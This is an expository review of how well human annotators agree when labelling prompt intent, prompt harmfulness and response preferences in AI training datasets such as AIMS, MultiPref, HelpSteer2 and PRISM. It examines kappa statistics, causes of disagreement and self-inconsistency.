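Annotators can also describe the intent in their own words. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected such descriptions for 1,275 prompts in a dataset called AIMS to train safety classifiers, models that decide whether a prompt is harmful. A prompt's wording alone often doesn't settle this, because people can hide a harmful request inside a story, and harmless prompts can contain alarming words.

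The researchers chose difficult prompts. They trained three small classifiers on part of an existing safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and kept prompts that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. WildGuardMix marks 70.1% of these prompts as adversarial, meaning worded to get past a model's safeguards.

Six students who had taken courses in language processing practised on 30 shared prompts and then labelled about 320 each. They saw only the prompt and described in one sentence what the user was mainly trying to obtain. The guidelines required them to infer this from the text alone, without assuming motives it didn't support. They then rated the prompt as completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful. Half of the annotations took less than 57 seconds.

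Annotators could flag prompts that were nonsensical or too ambiguous. Ferrao and colleagues removed 222 of the 1,946 annotations, mostly because of these flags, leaving 1,724. As with InstructGPT, the agreement figures therefore exclude some of the least clear prompts. The rule about motivation probably also raised agreement, since it steers annotators towards a literal reading, which can be wrong. For "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?", the recorded intent is to get ways to insult someone and the prompt is labelled completely harmful, though a novelist looking for dialogue could type the same question.

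At least two people annotated 225 of the prompts, which gave 945 pairs of annotations to compare. Two people rarely write identical sentences, so Ferrao and colleagues used a small language model to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the vectors u and v of two sentences, they calculated

`cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)`

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, as they roughly are when two sentences are unrelated. The average between two annotators' descriptions was 0.62. Descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, scored 0.50 against the human ones. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that people's descriptions are close in meaning and that the model doesn't reliably recover the user's goal.

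The first conclusion is hard to assess without knowing the typical scores for two good paraphrases and for two descriptions of different prompts on the same topic. The second assumes that the annotators had correctly identified the goal themselves. The students also worked from the same guidelines, so their descriptions may be similar partly because they share a style.

Two descriptions of a prompt's intent can also start in almost the same way but lead an annotator to prefer different responses. One AIMS prompt asks for a chemistry lecture about an invented substance that resembles the poison ricin. One trained classifier described the intent as creating "a hypothetical substance" and labelled the prompt safe. Another described it as creating a substance similar to ricin, which is highly toxic, and labelled the prompt harmful.

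Ferrao and colleagues also had a domain expert and a second rater each compare 100 model-written intents with the annotator's versions and grade them as good, decent or bad matches. The two raters often disagreed about whether the descriptions meant the same thing. They gave the same grade 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.477. When good and decent matches were combined, they agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.597.

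### Why the harm labels changed

After Ferrao and colleagues merged the four harm ratings into safe and harmful, the annotators' kappa was 0.55. The researchers point out that most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, but the two uncertain ratings fall on opposite sides of the line between safe and harmful, so a small difference can reverse the label. If annotators called about half of the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators gave the same prompt opposite labels a little over a fifth of the time.

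The annotators' labels matched the original WildGuardMix labels for about 72% of prompts. The label changed from safe to harmful for 15.2% of all prompts and from harmful to safe for 12.3%. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%). Ferrao and colleagues suggest that disguised requests misled automated labelling more than they misled people.

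That is plausible, but the way they chose the prompts would have lowered the match anyway. They kept the prompts that were hardest for classifiers trained on WildGuardMix to label, and the dataset's own labels are likely to be least reliable on those prompts. The mismatch of about 28% is also not much larger than the annotators' disagreement with each other, so a good part of it may reflect ambiguous prompts.

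A training experiment gives the new labels some support. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts, first with the original labels and then with the new ones. Its average F1 score on other safety benchmarks rose from 0.800 to 0.811, and to 0.822 when they added the written intents. The written intents therefore help predict how other people label harm, but this result is not evidence of what the prompt writers wanted.

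It is hard to see how anyone could tell from the text of one prompt whether its intent is harmful. A self-described civil engineer asks for a controlled way to "eradicate a massive, antique infrastructure". The prompt is annotated as harmful, but all the classifiers in Ferrao and colleagues' error analysis labeled it safe and described it as a request for a demolition guide. The researchers concede that this description is "not obviously incorrect".

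### Guessing what a user would like

Annotators of preference data have to look beyond the task and decide which response the user would prefer. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, tested a version of this judgement. They had language models play users with different personality traits, who talked to another model about hotels and restaurants. Crowd workers then read pairs of these conversations and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying, or answered "About the same". They were supposed to consider things like tone, clarity and how well the system suited the user's way of communicating, but not whether it completed the task.

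Two crowd workers judged each of 175 pairs of conversations. They gave the same answer for 47.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.189. Excluding ties, agreement was 65.1% and kappa 0.304, still much lower than for types of coding task. Some of the simulated users gave the workers little evidence to judge by. Two language models rated how visible each trait was in the conversations, and the average was about 1 out of 5 for introversion and almost zero for closed-mindedness, the opposite of openness. The two conversations in a pair were also separate simulations, so the workers weren't comparing two replies to the same message.

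The crowd workers agreed with the same two models' verdicts on satisfaction 76.3% of the time and with each other 65.1% of the time, excluding ties. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are reliable judges, but the models may just have been good at predicting what a typical outsider would say. If each pair has one typical answer and each person independently gives it 77.5% of the time, two people will agree 65% of the time (0.775² + 0.225²), and a judge that always gives the typical answer will match 77.5% of people's choices. The observed figures are close to these. The users were simulated, so no real user could say whether the typical outsider was right.

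### What someone did and why they did it

The clearest comparison between judging what a speaker did and judging why comes from research outside chatbots. In *Did they answer?*, Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021) collected up to seven judgements on each of 1,000 questions and answers from US congressional hearings, using a pool of 68 crowd workers. The workers first judged whether the witness had answered the question, shifted to a different one, or said they couldn't answer. They then judged the witness's intent. For example, a witness who shifted the question might be correcting a false assumption or dodging.

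The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.652 for what the witness did and only 0.376 for the witness's intent. For example, when Mark Zuckerberg told a congresswoman that it "might be useful to clarify what actually happened", one annotator thought he really wanted to clarify matters, while another thought he was going off on a tangent to avoid the question.

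Annotators' feelings towards a witness were only weakly related to the labels they chose, and annotators with similar feelings agreed only slightly more. The wording of the answers was more informative. "Yes" strongly indicated a direct answer, but the same words were most associated with honest and dishonest versions of "I can't answer".

This result carries over only partly to prompts. Ferracane and colleagues chose argumentative hearings because they wanted material that people would interpret differently, and their intent labels concern sincerity. A witness may have reasons to hide their purpose, but most people who ask a chatbot for help do not. The adversarial prompts in AIMS are more like the hearings in this respect.

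### Does agreement fall from task to taste?

Put together, the figures seem to show that agreement falls as the question moves from the type of task to a person's purpose and then to their taste:

| What annotators judged | Study | Annotators | Items | Options | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer is rejecting or correcting the agent's work | Baumann and colleagues | Two researchers | 90 | 4 | 0.832 |
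| Type of coding task | Baumann and colleagues | Two researchers | 90 | 7, plus "other" | 0.709 |
| Intent of a request to Grok | Bobek and colleagues | Two research assistants | 500 | 9 | 0.673 |
| Developer's style of working with the agent | Baumann and colleagues | Two researchers | 90 | 4 | 0.662 |
| What a witness did | Ferracane and colleagues | Crowd workers | 1,000 | 3 | 0.652 (alpha) |
| Whether a prompt is harmful | Ferrao and colleagues | Students | 225 | 2, merged from 4 | 0.55 |
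| Why the witness did it | Ferracane and colleagues | Crowd workers | 1,000 | 2 for each act | 0.376 (alpha) |
| Which system a user would prefer | Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | Crowd workers | 175 | 3 | 0.189 |

We can't conclude this from the table because the studies differ in too many other ways. The researchers near the top of the table had written their own categories, while the lowest figures come from crowd workers. The number of categories matters too. Baumann and colleagues' annotators agreed more often on a developer's working style (71 of 90) than on the type of task (68 of 90), but kappa was lower for style because chance agreement was higher, at about 38% compared with 16% for tasks. With only 90 items, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the differences between 0.709, 0.673 and 0.662 mean very little.

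Comparisons within a study avoid some of these problems, but their results are mixed. The hearings fit the pattern well. The Grok requests don't, because the research assistants agreed less about the topic of a conversation (0.558) than about the intent of the request, although they had to judge the topic of the whole thread and could choose several. The highest figure in the table doesn't fit either, because it concerns a user's attitude, not the type of task. However, the annotators could read the whole conversation so far when making that judgement, and developers tend to be blunt when they want something undone.

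Agreement in these results seems to depend more on how much the text and its context reveal than on whether a question concerns task or taste. In *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025), two annotators decided when an AI agent operating a phone should stop and consult its user, and wrote the message it should send. Their kappa for whether to stop was 0.64. Whenever both thought the agent should stop, their messages meant the same thing, presumably because the task and the screen made it clear what was missing. Annotators in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* also agreed closely about details stated in complete queries.

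High agreement on categories can therefore hide the differences that matter for preference labels. For example, every annotator might classify the PostgreSQL prompt as role play and still disagree about which kind of role play its author wants.

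## How much disagreement in preference data comes from different readings of the prompt?

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of how often annotators disagree because they understood a prompt differently. They examined the causes of disagreement in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that the task was underspecified in about a fifth of the contested pairs. That is roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. Both figures are uncertain because the researchers had to infer the causes, and disagreements about things like length may also come from different ideas of what the user wanted.

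### Agreement in the public datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses one of the oldest public preference datasets, which comes from Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at each step. They chose the more helpful and honest reply, or the more harmful one if their job was to provoke bad behaviour. They were judging replies to their own messages, so these are first-party labels, although someone who writes messages for pay may not need the answers.

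*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 63% agreement among Anthropic's annotators. The figure is second-hand and isn't corrected for chance. It may also understate how well outsiders agree with each other, because anyone who rejudged a crowdworker's pair of responses had not taken part in the conversation, while the crowdworker had. Anthropic did little to raise agreement. According to a passage Coyne quotes, the researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and hoped diverse data would be worth about as much as a smaller, more heavily filtered dataset.

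MultiPref has 10,461 response pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness. The same annotators also compared the two responses directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released those comparisons. The best source for a chance-corrected agreement figure on Anthropic's data is *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), in which new annotators judged 720 pairs from that data.

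| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Scale | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 1, who also wrote the messages | Choice of one response | Raw percentage, second-hand | 63% |
| 720 of the same pairs, judged again | 2 | 5 points, with a tie | Weighted kappa | 0.43 |
| MultiPref | 4 | 5 points, with a tie | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, ratings of single responses | 3–5 | 5 points | Weighted kappa | 0.465 at first, 0.791 in the final data |
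| HelpSteer2, differences between those ratings | 3–5 | Rating of one response minus the other | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3–5 | 6 points, no tie | Weighted kappa | 0.489 raw, 0.843 and 0.878 after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5, of which 3 kept | 6 points, no tie | Weighted kappa | 0.890 after filtering |

Filtering makes the largest difference to measured agreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when Wang and colleagues removed outlying labels and the most contested pairs, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs with an average preference of zero. They later removed outlying labels and the most contested pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference too, and reported a kappa of 0.890. That analysis kept pairs with an average preference of zero, so its kappa is best compared with 0.843, although Wang and colleagues compare it with 0.878.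 None of these filtered figures can be compared with MultiPref's 0.268. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) name HelpSteer3 among the datasets in which a substantial share of pairs receive split votes.

Weighted kappa also depends on how boldly annotators use the scale. With the squared weights that all these datasets use, it is

`weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference between annotators / mean squared difference expected by chance)`

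Kappa compares how much annotators differ with how much they would differ by chance, so it rises when their answers are more spread out, even if the annotators are no closer to each other. This may explain why kappa is lower in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference (0.857) than in the general part (0.896). A different vendor handled the multilingual part, and its annotators more often called a response only slightly better. The standard deviation of overall preferences was 1.70 in the multilingual part and 2.04 in the general part. If annotators in both parts typically differed by the same amount, the narrower spread alone would give the multilingual part a kappa of about 0.85.

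Measured agreement also depends on the type of judgment. HelpSteer2 reports kappas for ratings, differences between ratings and direct comparisons, all before most of the filtering. The kappa for differences is the lowest (0.389), probably because each difference contains the errors of both ratings. The other two are 0.465 and 0.489.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports the average share of annotators who chose the majority option in several datasets. It was 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for a set of Reddit summaries. These figures are hard to interpret because small groups produce majorities by chance. If annotators chose by coin toss, the average majority share would be 69% in groups of four and about 65% in groups of seven or eight, which is about the number who judged each Reddit pair. MultiPref's 63% is below the 69% expected by chance,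 presumably because of how the calculation treats ties.

The amount of disagreement in a dataset depends on what counts as disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that MultiPref's two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. The two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 27.6% of pairs, and in almost a quarter of those the experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers'. All four annotators therefore gave the same verdict on only about 21% of pairs. But in many of the other 79%, at least one annotator called a tie, which is a much milder disagreement than choosing the opposite response.

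### Ten causes of disagreement

To exclude the mildest disagreements, Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which annotators preferred different responses and at least one had a significant preference. This rule selected 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They had access to all the HelpSteer2 annotations, including those that NVIDIA had removed before releasing the data. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

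The gap between 39% and 24% could exist even if MultiPref's prompts were just as clear as HelpSteer2's. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, while HelpSteer2 usually has three, and each extra annotator is another chance for someone to disagree. For example, if every annotator had a 20% chance of choosing the less popular response, three annotators would split on 48% of pairs and four would split on 59%. The two datasets also use different rating formats.

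Zhang and colleagues developed their list of causes by reading 100 contested pairs from each dataset. Three of them then independently labelled another 50 from each to test how well they agreed. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
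| Format | Two ways of organising a comparison of Chinese hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Listing or rejecting physical ways to discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
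| Complying or refusing | Helping or not with a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of objecting to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The researchers classify verbosity, format, aesthetic taste and complexity as response style, and the next four causes as refusals. Some refusal categories are empty for HelpSteer2, probably because of its prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, many of which crowdworkers wrote to provoke a model. How often each cause appears therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and a dataset with longer or more detailed prompts could have a much smaller share of underspecified tasks.

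Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' mistakes. That category is too broad for studying intent because it includes both annotators' tastes and their interpretations of the prompt. One annotator may choose the short answer about the necklace because they dislike long answers, and another may give the same label because they think the asker wants a quick opinion.

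### What the 20% means

The 20% and 22% are shares of contested pairs. Contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, so the shares of all pairs are 7.8% (0.39 × 0.20) and 5.3% (0.24 × 0.22). The samples were also small. A figure of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 11 with 50.

These figures could be too low because Zhang and colleagues count a task as underspecified only when the two responses address different valid interpretations of it. Annotators can interpret a prompt differently even when both responses reflect the same interpretation. Suppose both responses to the PostgreSQL prompt imitate a command line, but one adds a friendly introduction. An annotator who thinks the user wants a character to talk to may prefer the introduction, while one who thinks the user wants to practise commands may find it irritating. A researcher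 would probably attribute this disagreement to verbosity or style.

Some of the other categories also seem to involve intent. Zhang and colleagues say complexity disputes concern responses for "users with different backgrounds and goals", and an annotator can only guess that background and those goals from the prompt. Someone who has just overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" may not know what the Copenhagen interpretation is, but a physics student would. The garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??", appears under capabilities, but the main difficulty is working out what the user is asking. Whether a response is safe can also depend on who is asking and why, as with the self-described civil engineer in the AIMS data.

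The percentages in the table put a rough limit on how much disagreement could come from different readings of the prompt. If every dispute about verbosity or complexity were about what the user needed, intent would be involved in 38% to 68% of contested MultiPref pairs and 44% to 76% of contested HelpSteer2 pairs, depending on how much the categories overlap. As shares of all pairs, these ranges are 15–27% and 11–18%. The upper ends are very unlikely to be right, since people have tastes about length that have nothing to do with the user.

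Even the 20% may be too high, because Zhang and colleagues worked out the causes afterwards, and a prompt can have two valid interpretations without the annotators having different ones. Both might have thought of the command line, and one might still have preferred the other response because it was better written. The annotators who judged Parry and colleagues' query about the Paris airport disagreed in this way, despite sharing an interpretation.

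The categories also overlap. The percentages add up to 161 for MultiPref and 162 for HelpSteer2, so a contested pair has about 1.6 causes on average. Zhang and colleagues did not rank the causes, so an underspecified task may be only a minor cause in some of these pairs.

The researchers also disagreed with each other fairly often about the causes. Their kappa, which counted two researchers as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave credit for partly matching sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Neither statistic measures how well they agreed about underspecification in particular.

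Zhang and colleagues report a similar figure for different prompts in the same paper. They trained a reward model to predict disagreement, used it to pick the 50 prompts likely to be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark based on real users' requests, and checked these by hand. Eight (16%) had disagreements about an underspecified task, while 21 (42%) had disagreements about whether to comply or refuse. This only weakly supports the 20% figure, because the prompts come from the extreme end of the model's predictions.

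NVIDIA's experience with HelpSteer2 also suggests that unclear prompts contributed to disagreement. Wang and colleagues worked with their vendor to clarify how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as judging helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.706. But over the same period they also removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three most similar ratings, so it's impossible to tell how much the clarifications helped.

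### Changing the annotators or the question

If the prompt were the main source of disagreement, the same pairs of responses should divide annotators regardless of who the annotators are or how the question is asked. Several studies have changed either the annotators or the question.

Jha compared the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, and found that the two groups chose opposite responses in 9.2% of them. These are the easier pairs, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. But including the other pairs requires a rule for breaking ties, and the figure then ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), highly trained internal annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% and chose opposite responses on 4.5%, so in most of their disagreements one group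 saw no difference in quality.

These results show that it matters who judges a pair, but they don't show why. Experts may imagine a more knowledgeable asker, or they may just notice more errors. As in Voorhees's search evaluations, many of the differences averaged out. Jha found that the six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order whichever group's labels he used. But he estimates an 86% probability that changing the group would move at least one model in a ranking of ten.

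Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time when they judged only helpfulness and 66.5% when they judged only safety, but 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Two people who read a prompt the same way can still weigh helpfulness and safety differently, so some of the disagreement in datasets that ask for an overall preference doesn't come from different readings of the prompt.

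Dsouza and Kovatchev tried to separate the effects of the items, the annotators and the format of the task. They had 33 computer science students judge 360 pairs from the helpful half of Anthropic's data and 360 from the harmless half. Two students judged each item, each rating the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, comparing them in pairs. The instructions left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations, which makes the fragmentation that Coyne warns about more likely.

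Overall agreement was similar in both formats. Two students had the same preference for 54% of pairs when it was inferred from their ratings (kappa 0.38) and for 59% when they compared the responses directly (kappa 0.40). But the strong disagreements were on largely different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev call an item ambiguous if two students' answers were at least three points apart, regardless of the prompt. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and chance alone would give roughly 0.1 to 0.15. The researchers conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format and that disagreement depends more on task design than on the individual items.

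The students were also inconsistent with themselves. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the preference they stated directly for only 60% of pairs, hardly more often than two different students agreed when using the same format. The difference is somewhat clearer after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.50. If students had disagreed mostly because each had a fixed reading of the prompt, they should have agreed with themselves much more than with each other.

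The researchers then replaced the students with small language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and inferred each model's preference from how predictable each response was under that model. The models mostly agreed with one another, with kappas generally above 0.8. The items the models disagreed on had an overlap of less than 0.07 with those the students disagreed on. These models are now old, and predictability measures preference only indirectly, so the result doesn't show how current models would judge the same pairs.

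The study is evidence against the idea that a fixed set of unclear prompts causes most disagreement, but it doesn't rule out a large role for interpretation. The two formats define strong disagreement differently. Two students can rate a response similarly and still choose opposite sides in a direct comparison. The format may also change how someone understands the prompt. A student who sees only the talking PostgreSQL character might rate it well without thinking of another interpretation. If the imitation command line appears beside it, the student may realise that the user wanted the command line.

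## Is a disagreement a different reading, or noise?

Dsouza and Kovatchev's students contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted each other, so some of the disagreement in preference data must come from something less stable than an annotator's reading of the prompt. There are four main explanations for a label that differs from other people's, or from the same annotator's label on another day. The annotator may have slipped, by misclicking or reading a response too quickly. They may have had no opinion and answered only because the form required it. They may have made up a judgement on the spot, based on whatever stood out at that moment. Or they may have a settled judgement based on a different reading of the prompt, as when someone is sure that the person who wrote the PostgreSQL prompt wants a command line.

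Only the last of these is about intent. Zhang and colleagues group disagreements by subject, such as length or safety, but a disagreement about length can come from either a mistake or a settled judgement.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out which kind of answer they have before deciding how to combine them. They draw on older research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random, apparently because they had no opinion on it. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have also found that people may choose A over B but give B the higher score, which suggests that they construct the preference while answering.

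Each kind of answer should fail different tests:

| Test | What the annotator does | What an inconsistent result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Judges the same item again later | A slip, no opinion, or a judgement made up on the spot |
| Rewording | Judges the same request in other words | A judgement made up on the spot |
| Reversed order | Judges the same two responses in swapped positions | Little attention, or a habit of picking one side |
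| Related items | Judges several items about the same value | No coherent view of that value |

None of these tests can detect a settled judgement under another reading, because someone who holds one will pass them all.

### The same person, the same response

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. The first, PRISM, contains conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants wrote a prompt, then rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Because participants rated responses to their own prompts, these are first-party labels, and any inconsistency can't come from guessing what a stranger wanted.

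Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of these 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed at least slightly.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. An appendix table with the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, and the median seems to have been calculated from that set. If they matched the pairs in this larger set by prompt alone, it would include different models' responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

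The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them as follows:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
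| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. A study by Abercrombie and colleagues, cited by Xu and Jurgens, is a better guide. Its annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

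The classification is also less informative than it looks. All 44 cases come from repeated items, so the test itself didn't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. The researchers did that by judging, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They could think of no such preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But a participant might score the reply to "Hello" 100 once because it is a perfect reply, and 50 another time because there is nothing in it to judge, which would be a change in how they understood the scale. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

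Some of the repeats may have been rated at the same time. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) explains that after the first turn of a conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model at each turn, and that these were much more alike than the responses in the first turn. If the model wrote the same text twice, a participant would have had two identical responses to score, and may have assumed that one was supposed to be better. This could explain some of the mid-conversation cases, such as a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" that scored 100 and 50. It can't fully explain the greeting, because no single turn could have shown the same model's reply three times.

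One of the 14 constructed preferences directly concerns intent. A participant asked for help writing a small story about chicken and dumplings, and the model gave advice on writing a cookbook. The participant scored this response 100 one time and 50 the other, so even someone who knows what a prompt means may not score responses to it reliably.

### Seven pairs of prompts

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), US-based annotators rated how harmful prompts were. No annotator had rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. These gave 673 comparisons between two ratings by the same person, and in 240 of them (36%) the ratings were at least 15 points apart.

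Many of those differences were reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to be rated higher, for example because it asked for more graphic animal cruelty. According to their appendix, annotators rated that prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 comparisons. (The main text defines this category differently, but that definition would produce more than 240 large differences.) Without those 106, the share of inconsistent comparisons falls from 36% to 20%.

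For the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of comparisons differed by more than 30 points, but the pairs varied a lot:

| Subject of both prompts | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

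The two prompts about the app had nearly the same average rating, so individual annotators must have changed their ratings in both directions, which looks like noise. For the reactor prompts, annotators as a group rated the second wording 15 points lower. One annotator gave the first wording 100 and the second 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat the reactor prompts as the same dangerous request in different words. The first asks how to override a control system while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdowns. An annotator could imagine a saboteur behind the first and a reckless plant manager behind the second. If the annotator then judged the prompts differently, the difference would reflect two readings of intent, not a judgement made up on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher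 decided which pairs were equivalent, and that any difference in wording could arguably matter.

A simpler objection is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge unambiguous items consistently, though they give no figures. They also say that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which plain carelessness wouldn't explain. The table above somewhat supports this second reply, because random clicking should have affected the harmless Goldman Sachs questions about as much as the other two pairs. However, annotators may have read the technical prompts less carefully because those were harder to understand.

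### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and raises average ratings by 13 points. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

`inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of their ratings`

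An annotator's ratings can vary a lot within a theme without the annotator being inconsistent. Suppose a theme has five prompts about animal cruelty, from mild to extreme. One annotator rates them all 90. Another finds the mild ones harmless and gives 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90. Only the second annotator's ratings vary within the theme, but both may give exactly the same ratings next week. The first annotator also has a much higher average. This could explain at least part of the finding that annotators with lower ratios tended to give higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency.

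Their statistical model fits this explanation fairly well. The ratio varied more between themes than between annotators (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), as it would if some themes contained a wider range of prompts. The annotators' age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the variation.

The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

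It isn't clear where the 18.6% comes from. In the appendix simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with using all the annotators, using only the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some of the changes may therefore come from using a different set of people, regardless of which half the researchers remove.

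All of these labels record whether a prompt is harmful, not which of two responses is better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Annotators who didn't notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they couldn't see the two side by side. Participants raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

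Some then justified the response they had rejected. For example, one person had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

One would expect this if many choices were made up on the spot, but other explanations are possible. A person can have a good reason for choosing one of two unfamiliar texts and forget a minute later which one it was. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Nine who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some written explanations also matched the response the person had originally chosen, even though they hadn't reported a swap.

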